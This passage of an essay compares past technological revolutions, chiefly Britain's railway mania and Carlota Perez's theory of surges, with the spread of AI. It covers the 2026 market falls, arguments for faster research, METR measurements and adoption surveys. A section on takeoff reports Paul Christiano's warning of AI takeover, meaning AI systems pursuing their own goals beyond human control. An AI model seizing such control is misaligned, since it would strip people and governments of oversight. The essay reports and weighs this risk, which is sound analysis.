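The second surge shows the pattern most clearly. By 1844 Britain had 2,240 miles of railway, and the companies were doing well. Investors expected new lines to do equally well. Parliament had to approve each one, and in 1845 it authorised about 3,000 miles, roughly as much as in the previous fifteen years combined, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. In 1846 it passed 263 more railway Acts, authorising another 9,500 miles.

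Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have known from trustworthy figures available at the time that there would be too little demand. Rough arithmetic supports this. In 1845 a mile of railway line cost about £35,000 to build and took in about £3,470 a year before running costs, so there was little room for takings to fall. The lines authorised in 1846 alone would have made the network nearly five times as long, so traffic would have had to grow almost fivefold to keep each mile as busy.

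Railway building at its peak took 7 percent of Britain's annual output, half of all investment in the country. Odlyzko estimates that spending over the whole mania came to between 15 and 20 percent of a year's output. Railway shares lost 64 percent of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who with her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one line, lost heavily.

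Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines, but the rest stayed in use. By 1860 Britain had about 10,000 miles of track, more than four times as much as before the mania. The shareholders had paid for a network that benefited everyone else. Crafts's estimates fit this part of the theory, since steam added almost twice as much to yearly growth in the two decades after 1850 as in the two before.

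Railway law fits this view less well, because Parliament passed some of the most useful acts before the crash. An Act of 1844 made companies run at least one cheap train each weekday, at a penny a mile. The Gauge Act of 1846 fixed the distance between the rails on most new lines at 4 feet 8½ inches. The Great Western Railway already had many miles of seven-foot track, and the last of it survived until 1892. If Parliament had waited until after the boom to set a standard, there would have been far more track to convert.

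After the crash, Parliament passed an Act in 1854 that stopped railways from favouring some customers over others, and another in 1855 that let shareholders in ordinary companies limit their losses. But it missed an obvious chance to reform railway accounts in 1849, when shareholders discovered that George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter, had been paying dividends out of capital. In 1851 it abolished the separate railway commission it had set up five years earlier, and it did not require railways to publish accounts in a standard form until 1868, after a second building boom had helped to bring down the bank Overend Gurney.

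### Preparing for the turning point

In a passage of her book reproduced in the newsletter Stratechery, Perez argues that people develop new social arrangements in scattered places during installation, and that governments bring them together after the crash. By then, recession has sobered financiers and an angry public wants change. The useful work before a crash is therefore to try out ideas on a small scale, so that they are ready when governments act.

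In research for her next book, Perez lists three things that leading countries did before each golden age. They gave technology a direction and built a civil service able to pursue it. They restrained monopolies and reconnected finance with production. They also reduced inequality through welfare, education and public works. After 1945, strong unions, the welfare state and home ownership gave workers the money to buy what the mass-production industries made, which also benefited business.

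Governments can miss the chance, as Perez thinks they did after the crashes of 2000 and 2008, when they rescued finance with cheap money instead of reforming it. Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. The depression that helped Franklin Roosevelt pass the New Deal also helped Hitler into power, and Perez says that populists of both kinds appear at every turning point. She still believes that capitalism makes big changes only in a major crisis, but the British railway laws suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for technical standards.

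### Where AI belongs

Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution. It depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she treats it as a possible third stage of the computing surge. Her closest parallel is plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and changed almost every industry without starting a new surge. Some technologies that arrive during one surge do become part of the next. Cheap steel appeared during the railway age and became the core of the next revolution, and Perez thinks AI could likewise combine with biotechnology and new materials in a sixth revolution.

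She kept to this view in 2025, calling AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution. She said that revolution's installation period and turning point had both already lasted longer than in any earlier surge. In August 2025 she told a Financial Times columnist, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash" (*Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2025). She feared that a burst AI bubble could cause wider upheaval, because investors were chasing speculative assets such as cryptocurrency and global debt exceeded three times yearly world output. The list of talks on her website, *Videos of Lectures and Panels*, ends in December 2025, before the market falls of the following autumn.

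Her argument that AI is not a new revolution because it depends on earlier technology is weak by itself. Computers depend on electricity, and railways depended on existing ironworks and steam engines, yet she counts both as the start of something new. Her definition gives her a stronger argument, since it requires a new revolution to have its own cheap input and its own infrastructure, and AI runs on the chips and networks of the computer revolution. Even that is less clear than it was, now that companies are building data centres on a scale that looks like a new infrastructure.

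Other writers use the same theory or related ones and reach different answers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) presents AI as the latest of six waves of innovation. Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025) summarises the case made by the strategy writer Nicolas Colin, who compares AI to lean production, which made mass production more efficient in the 1970s without replacing it. He points out that the money has come from giant companies working on well-understood problems, whereas the start of a surge is usually patchy and hard to notice. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports that the analyst Ben Thompson admires Perez's work but disagrees with her about when computing entered its deployment phase.

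If AI opens a sixth surge, Perez's scheme implies that governments should allow several decades of experiment while protecting the people who lose out. If AI is instead part of a mature computing surge, its potential is already clear enough for governments to steer it now.

### The market falls of late 2026

Spending on AI looks like a frenzy. Capital spending on AI by the largest cloud companies roughly doubled to nearly $1 trillion in 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026). That equals about 3 percent of America's yearly output, compared with 7 percent for British railways at their peak. The companies have more than doubled their bond issues in a year, and the forecasting firm Capital Economics expects the four biggest to spend more cash in 2027 than they earn. In 2025 the world spent over $400 billion on AI data centres and about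 $60 billion on AI services, according to Hindustan Times' *Reading the tea leaves on a bubble in the AI space*.

Share prices then fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). It was slightly lower on 4 December. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026) from 24/7 Wall St. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman says the big cloud companies' shares had fallen 27 percent from their peak and insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. He leaves open whether this is a real turning point.

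These falls are small compared with earlier crashes. The S&P 500, a broader American index, lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002. Speculative investment also continued into late November. On 19 November investors bought about $81 billion of shares in the AI company Anthropic in the largest first sale of shares on record, and the price rose 17 percent that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

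Share prices can also fall long before building stops. British railway spending peaked a few years after the rush for permits. A strategist interviewed by Fortune (2026) in August expected AI capital spending to peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027. Cancelled data centres and unpaid debts would be better evidence of a crash than a one-month fall in share prices.

Even a full crash would not be a turning point in Perez's sense unless governments changed how they regulate finance and share out the gains. She does not think the crash of 2000 or the crash of 2008 led to a deployment period. A crash could also make reform harder to pay for. In a Bloomberg scenario that Insider.gr describes, a 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 cuts American growth in 2027 from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Krugman expects a burst AI bubble to cause a recession, followed by several years of high unemployment.

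### How far the pattern holds

Perez has five cases, and the fifth is unfinished. Her starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, so the surges are only loosely regular. The dates also vary by source. Her book dates the mass-production surge from the Model T of 1908, her 2024 essay dates it from Ford's assembly line of 1913, and *Information and Communications Technologies for Sustainable Development Goals* (2018) dates the equivalent wave from 1930.

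The railways boomed in the 1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that the mania of the 1830s was huge and wildly speculative, yet made money for its investors. The boom of the 1860s, which ended with the failure of Overend Gurney, fell midway through Perez's Victorian golden age. Someone who knew only that a mania was under way could not have told which of the three it was.

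Other histories divide the past differently. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the economist Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions. He groups steam, railways and cotton machinery in the first, and electricity and the car in the second. He dates the revolutions by the inventions and the productivity growth they later produced, and his account doesn't require a crash. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents Perez's revolutions alongside other lists and places only two events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in its highest category.

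The timing of productivity growth also fits Perez's account poorly. American factories made their exceptional gains from electric motors in the 1920s, before the crash of 1929 and during what she treats as the installation period of mass production. She could reasonably answer that these were late gains from the previous surge, since she assigns electricity to the age of steel. But that would mean that surges overlap and that one period can look like both installation and deployment.

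The evidence for bubbles is better than the evidence for what follows them. Researchers at Texas Tech, Texas A&M and the Vlerick Business School found in 2018 that every truly revolutionary innovation of the past two centuries had set off a major stock bubble, according to Digi24's *Boom-ul IA ascunde o bulă speculativă uriașă*. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model that may explain why. In the model, each technology follows an S-curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies grow. Investment rises when supply meets strong demand, and later adds to supply. When investment or the spillover between technologies is too strong, the model produces irregular booms and busts. This supports the first half of Perez's account, but the model includes no governments or golden age, so it doesn't test the second half.

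Perez's defenders can point to her 2022 article, listed in *Articles and Blogs*, which gives six reasons for the delay in computing's golden age, chiefly the rise of China and a global financial system detached from production. These reasons may be right. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who has known Perez since 2005, writes that he asked her from time to time when deployment would begin, and she always answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened. If a crash counts as the correction only when a golden age follows, no crash could disprove the theory.

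She also denies claiming that technology decides the outcome. In her view, technology opens a range of possibilities and politics selects among them. This makes her theory more plausible but less useful for predicting when a boom will come. The Victorian boom began about three years after the railway panic, but the post-war boom began at least sixteen years after the crash of 1929, with a world war in between. A government that waited until the next crash to prepare would not know how long it had before the boom.

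## The view that AI will shorten the transition

In every transition described so far, people did all the inventing and reorganising. Engineers needed more than a century to make steam engines good enough for most factories, and architects worked out how to design electric factories one site at a time. Those who expect AI to shorten the transition think it will do much of this work itself, so past delays would be a poor guide to its length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. Much of the argument would hold without one.

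### The arithmetic of research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the claim that the supply of skilled researchers has historically set the pace of technology. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they use a figure of 4 percent. They measure AI's contribution as the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking.

Two trends make AI research effort grow much faster than human research effort. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models as the year before, and a model of any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. In late 2022 it cost $20 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a better model could do it for about $0.04. Together, the two trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year, which is growth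 of 2,400 percent a year, or 600 times the human rate.

This growth adds little to the world's research thinking while AI does only a small share of it. If AI did a thousandth as much as people, a 25-fold increase would add about 2 percent to the total. Just over two years after that starting point, AI would match all human researchers combined. The table continues from there, with human effort at that moment set to 1. The last column uses the lower growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse call conservative, which assumes that a lack of electric power has stopped training runs from growing.

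| Years after AI matches people | Human effort | Total if AI effort grows 25-fold a year | Total if AI effort grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 626 | 26 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 15,626 | 126 |
| 5 | 1.22 | About 9.8 million | 3,126 |

Ten times the effort would not bring ten times the progress. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work, and each field gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Growth models of the kind that MacAskill and Moorhouse use commonly express this as:

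new ideas per year = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is the stock of existing technology and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas. If φ is below 1, research effort has to keep growing for technology to grow at a steady rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold, or nearly double every year. Starting from 2, total effort would have to reach about 1,200, a level it would pass in the third year at the faster rate and in the fifth at the slower one. They estimate that ten years at the slower rate would bring more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace.

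The conclusion relies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's stated assumption that AI thinking can substitute for human research effort, so that progress depends only on how much thinking gets done. If research also needs laboratories, volunteers for drug trials and time for experiments to run, most of the thinking counted in the later rows of the table could not be put to use.

The 25-fold figure is also weak evidence about when AI will match human researchers. It includes the falling cost of abilities that models already have, and if a model cannot choose a good research question, running a million copies of it may not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that 25-fold is probably too low, because developers can use the same gains to run smarter models. They think AI is likely to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

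They are less sure about an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, which would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the efficiency of AI software, repeatedly. If one generation of AI researchers doubled the next one's performance but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold gain, the acceleration would soon fade. They think self-sustaining acceleration is about as likely as not. The 25-fold growth doesn't depend on it, since companies were already achieving that rate before AI did much of the research.

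### Why AI may escape some of the old delays

AI runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have, so a company can give every customer a better model on the same day. Toolmakers, by contrast, had to redesign their lathes before factories could get full value from electric motors.

AI also improves much faster than steam engines did. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026. Poor early versions should therefore hold AI back for less time than they held back steam. But rapid improvement can also cause delay if firms put off a costly redesign because they expect the next model to make it obsolete.

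Redesign took most of the time in electrification, and it is the step where AI differs most from a motor. David worried in 1990 that nothing forces firms to replace their codes and records, because these never wear out. An AI model can read old code, write its replacement and draft the new procedures, which makes replacement much cheaper. But a model that drafts a new air traffic control system can't make airlines and governments adopt it together.

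### What the measurements of late 2026 show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds on 50% of tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

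The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon's length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another. That would put the current horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

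Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results matter for the research-effort argument because researchers have to judge which questions are worth asking.

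AI companies' records of their own work show shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The 46 percent success rate implies a time horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

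Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases his case against fast forecasts on this. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, while forecasts from benchmark scores imply tasks more than thirty times as long. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the code might be up to ten times faster. That could explain the tenfold gap at 50 percent success but not all of the gap at 80 percent. On this evidence, AI is improving quickly at real research, but from a lower base than the 27-hour figure suggests.

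### The acceleration at Anthropic

Time horizons show what models can do, but the argument for a short transition also needs evidence that AI is speeding up research. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

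The public part of the case relies on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

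Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on the removed material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but the cuts leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

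In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a different reading of the public scores by the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the part of the evidence METR could show. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw more evidence than any of these critics, but it cannot check its reasoning in public as they can.

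In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a far higher number, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gains need not carry over to the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the answers were even roughly right, though, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain in progress. Something else would then be holding research back, which would weaken the assumption that thinking alone sets the pace.

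METR looked for obstacles of this kind in algorithms, computing power and data, and found none likely to halt progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Anthropic has told investors that it has crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it describes as two years of progress in one. Anthropic based this claim partly on what it expects from its next models.

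### What "slow takeoff" means

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They have argued for years about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, and "slow" could easily mislead a reader who knows the history of electricity.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, defined a slow AI takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. Even a slow takeoff would bring a generation's growth in four years, and output might then double again in one. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, because he expected somewhat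 less capable AI to transform the economy before more powerful AI arrived.

Christiano's recent warnings concern a much shorter period. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells's *Driverless* (2026) explains that by takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that even a president who wanted to stop them could not. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also sees "material risk" within six to eighteen months. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

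Much of Christiano's reasoning starts from mathematics. He argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. He conceded that AI research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. It also gets more money and attention, since automating it is a central aim of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

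If AI of that power did arrive within a year and output then began to double annually, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, because no four-year doubling would have come first. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year that a four-year doubling requires, so people relying on economic statistics for the first warning would get none. This is a weakness in Hanson's advice to watch growth and employment for early signs. But Christiano's probabilities are one expert's judgment, and they depend heavily on AI research turning out to be as easy to automate as mathematics.

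### Where research has to wait

Many discoveries depend on things that take time, no matter how much thinking goes into them. A drug trial has to follow patients for months or years, a physicist needs a particle accelerator, and a new material needs a pilot plant before a factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this. They expect AI to bring the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much smaller ones in high-energy physics and drug development. They also accept that equipment and AI thinking complement each other, so adding more thinking without more equipment brings diminishing returns.

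MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress is an average across fields and could be fast even if one field, such as medicine, stood still. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning each remaining experiment. To allow for physical delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply their estimate of the research effort needed by ten, which brings it to about a 10,000-fold increase. Their slower scenario gives a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, a thousand times the increase needed.

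The margin is large, but it applies only to thinking. If experiments are the constraint, more thinking may not produce more progress, however much is added. The factor of ten is also a guess. A different kind of estimate would be more convincing, such as how many useful experiments a laboratory could run in a year if an AI planned them all.

The claim about averages depends on how much each field counts. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that a century's worth of theorems in ten years is possible, but that would change daily life less than a century of progress in medicine. Fields also depend on one another, so better algorithms for designing drugs help patients only after the drugs have gone through trials.

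### Recursive technology and slow customers

Even a century of new inventions would affect most people only once firms and governments used them. The trading firm Citadel Securities makes this objection in a passage quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). It argues that people have wrongly assumed that the use of a recursive technology, one that helps to improve itself, will spread in a self-reinforcing way too. Adoption follows an S-curve, and it slows because integrating a technology into a firm is expensive, regulators step in and the last firms to adopt gain least.

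The blog agrees with this about existing firms but doubts that it settles the matter. New firms built around AI from the start could take customers from older ones that adapt slowly. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described this kind of displacement. It would make averages misleading, because a survey could find that few workers rely heavily on AI even as the firms employing those few take over the market.

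This should happen faster in industries where it is easier to start a competing firm. A few people with AI models can set up a software or design business in weeks, but a new hospital or airline takes longer because it needs licences, buildings and insurers willing to cover it. The blog also notes that very productive and very unproductive firms already coexist within the same industry, which suggests that the unproductive ones can survive for a long time.

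AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between AI's ability to do work and its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Recent progress makes both dates look outdated, and the researchers may have answered two similar questions inconsistently. Still, a gap of 69 years is hard to reconcile with the idea that use follows automatically from ability.

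Citadel's objection applies much less to AI research. A feedback loop in AI research needs adoption only inside a handful of companies, which are probably the most eager adopters anywhere. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. AI could therefore improve very quickly even if most of the economy adopted it slowly.

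Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions give society time to respond, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see that slowness as the main danger, because some effects of new technology, such as new weapons, do not depend on wide adoption. They imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days while the people involved think no faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

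## How fast AI is spreading through work and output

The speed of adoption matters whether slow adoption protects people or endangers them. American surveys now track it fairly well, provided that four measures are kept separate: how many people have used AI, how many workers use it on the job, what share of working hours involves it, and how many firms use it in production. In the table, the figures for people and hours cover only generative AI, while those for firms cover all kinds of AI.

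| What the surveys count (US) | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use AI for any purpose | 44.6 percent, August 2024 | 61.8 percent, May 2026 |
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3 percent, August 2024 | 45.2 percent, May 2026 |
| Share of all working hours that involve AI | 4.1 percent, 2024 | 6.3 percent, May 2026 |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7 percent, September 2023 | About 10 percent, autumn 2025 |
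| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3 percent, November 2025 | 25.0 percent, late October 2026 |

### People and workers

The figures for people come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents from a commercial panel of some 15 million people, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so the economists weight the answers to match the population. Their results for employment, hours and earnings are close to those of government surveys, which is a good reason to trust the survey.

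The wording of the questions is generous. To produce *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count anyone who says yes to using generative AI either at work or outside it. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Someone who asks a chatbot for help once a month can truthfully answer yes. Only 39.2 percent of workers had used it for work in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

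Other surveys give both higher and lower figures. Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work in early 2026, and 28 percent did so daily or weekly, according to Stockton in Tom's Hardware. Baily and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding from September 2025 that 21 percent of workers did at least some of their work with AI. In a 62-country survey for the OECD, fewer than 10 percent of people used AI for work every day, although 60 to 75 percent of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used it at least occasionally, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

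Bick and colleagues call American use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones involved generative AI. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only one in six occupations and no single task exceeded 70 percent. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ widely in whether they use AI. Clerical workers used it less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules.

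This pattern could change quickly. Workers with more experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks, and those who had found one good use were more likely to find others. If learning the first use is the main obstacle, as Bick and colleagues suspect, workers in each occupation who already use it will apply it to more tasks, even if few new people start.

The gap between trying AI and relying on it is wider in poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption above 50 percent of the population in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. World Bank figures suggest that 40 percent of formal businesses in Nigeria used AI in 2025, the same share as in the United States. But *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that Nigerians used Anthropic's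 chatbot, Claude, only a fifth as much as expected from their share of the world's working-age population, though they may prefer other chatbots.

### Working hours

The share of working hours is the best of these measures of how intensively people use AI, but also the least precise. Respondents say whether they used AI on one day, several days or every working day of the past week, and choose a range for the time they spent on it each day. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate each person's hours as the midpoint of the lowest and highest totals consistent with the answers, according to their notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. A person who works five days and uses AI for "1 to 4 hours" on each could have used it for 5 to 20 hours, and counts as 12.5.

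By this method, generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, and workers estimated that it saved them time equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours. For a forty-hour week, that averages about 53 minutes per worker, including those who don't use AI. Assuming that users work the same hours as other people, those who had used AI in the past week spent about six and a half hours with it and saved a little over two.

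FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, concludes that more workers are using AI and that existing users rely on it more. The figures support the first claim better. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose by 39 percent, and the share of hours spent using it rose by 54 percent, so about three-quarters of the growth in hours came from additional users. The time saved per user was a little under 6 percent of working hours in both years, although models improved greatly in between. Later adopters may have jobs that suit AI less well, which would hold the average down, but there is no sign in the figures that better models quickly save each worker more time.

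### Firms

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business answers once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which adds marketing, accounts and customer service. Willison (2026), a software developer, warns in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* against joining the two series into one line.

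The older, narrower question came closer to measuring AI in production, and its last readings, in autumn 2025, were about 10 percent. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that a firm that needs AI to make what it sells uses AI differently from one that only automates customer service. The broader measure rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

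The Bureau changed the wording again in October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the next survey the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, and the share answering yes fell to 24.2 percent. Nobody has shown that the new name caused these changes. The share answering yes reached 25.0 percent two weeks later, but small differences between surveys with different wording mean little.

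These percentages count every firm equally, whatever its size. In the survey's AI supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). By October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 28 percent of firms with fewer than 100.

Size also helps to explain why other surveys of firms give much higher figures. The consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in late 2025, but large corporations dominate its sample. More than half of businesses had paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but a firm can pay for a subscription that few of its staff use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on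 AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption well over short periods. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and about 9 percent were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Around the start of 2026, firms expected 22 percent to be using it by mid-year, and the surveyed rate in June and July was between 21 and 22 percent. This suggests that adoption is planned and fairly steady, at least over half a year.

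The OECD found in December 2026 that most firms that had adopted AI had not yet reorganised their processes around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). These firms are at the same stage as factories whose owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts.

### Comparing AI with the personal computer and the internet

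Appel and colleagues call the adoption speed of AI "unprecedented", while Esposito and Zhang call it fast "but not without precedent". Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. The table gives the share of workers who used each technology at work, based on surveys that Esposito and Zhang collected. Where a technology has two possible starting dates, the table counts from both.

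| Technology and starting date | Share of workers using it, by years since that date |
|---|---|
| Personal computer, from the first mass-market machines (1977) | 25 percent after 7 years, 46 percent after 16 |
| Personal computer, from the IBM PC (1981) | 25 percent after 3 years, 46 percent after 12 |
| Internet, from its commercial opening (1995) | 16 percent after 2 years, 26 percent after 5, 42 percent after 6 |
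| Generative AI, from GPT-2 (2019) | 33 percent after 5½ years, 45 percent after 7 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | 33 percent after less than 2 years, 45 percent after 3½ |

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measures each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT. By that method, AI has reached 45 percent of workers in three and a half years. The personal computer had reached 25 percent three years after the IBM PC, and the internet had reached between 16 and 26 percent at the same age. AI is therefore spreading about twice as fast as either.

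If we count from GPT-2 rather than ChatGPT, AI no longer leads the internet in speed of adoption, but it still leads the personal computer. ChatGPT is the better starting point for judging how quickly people take up a product, since few people used GPT-2. Counting from GPT-2 is more useful for judging how long society has had to see the technology coming.

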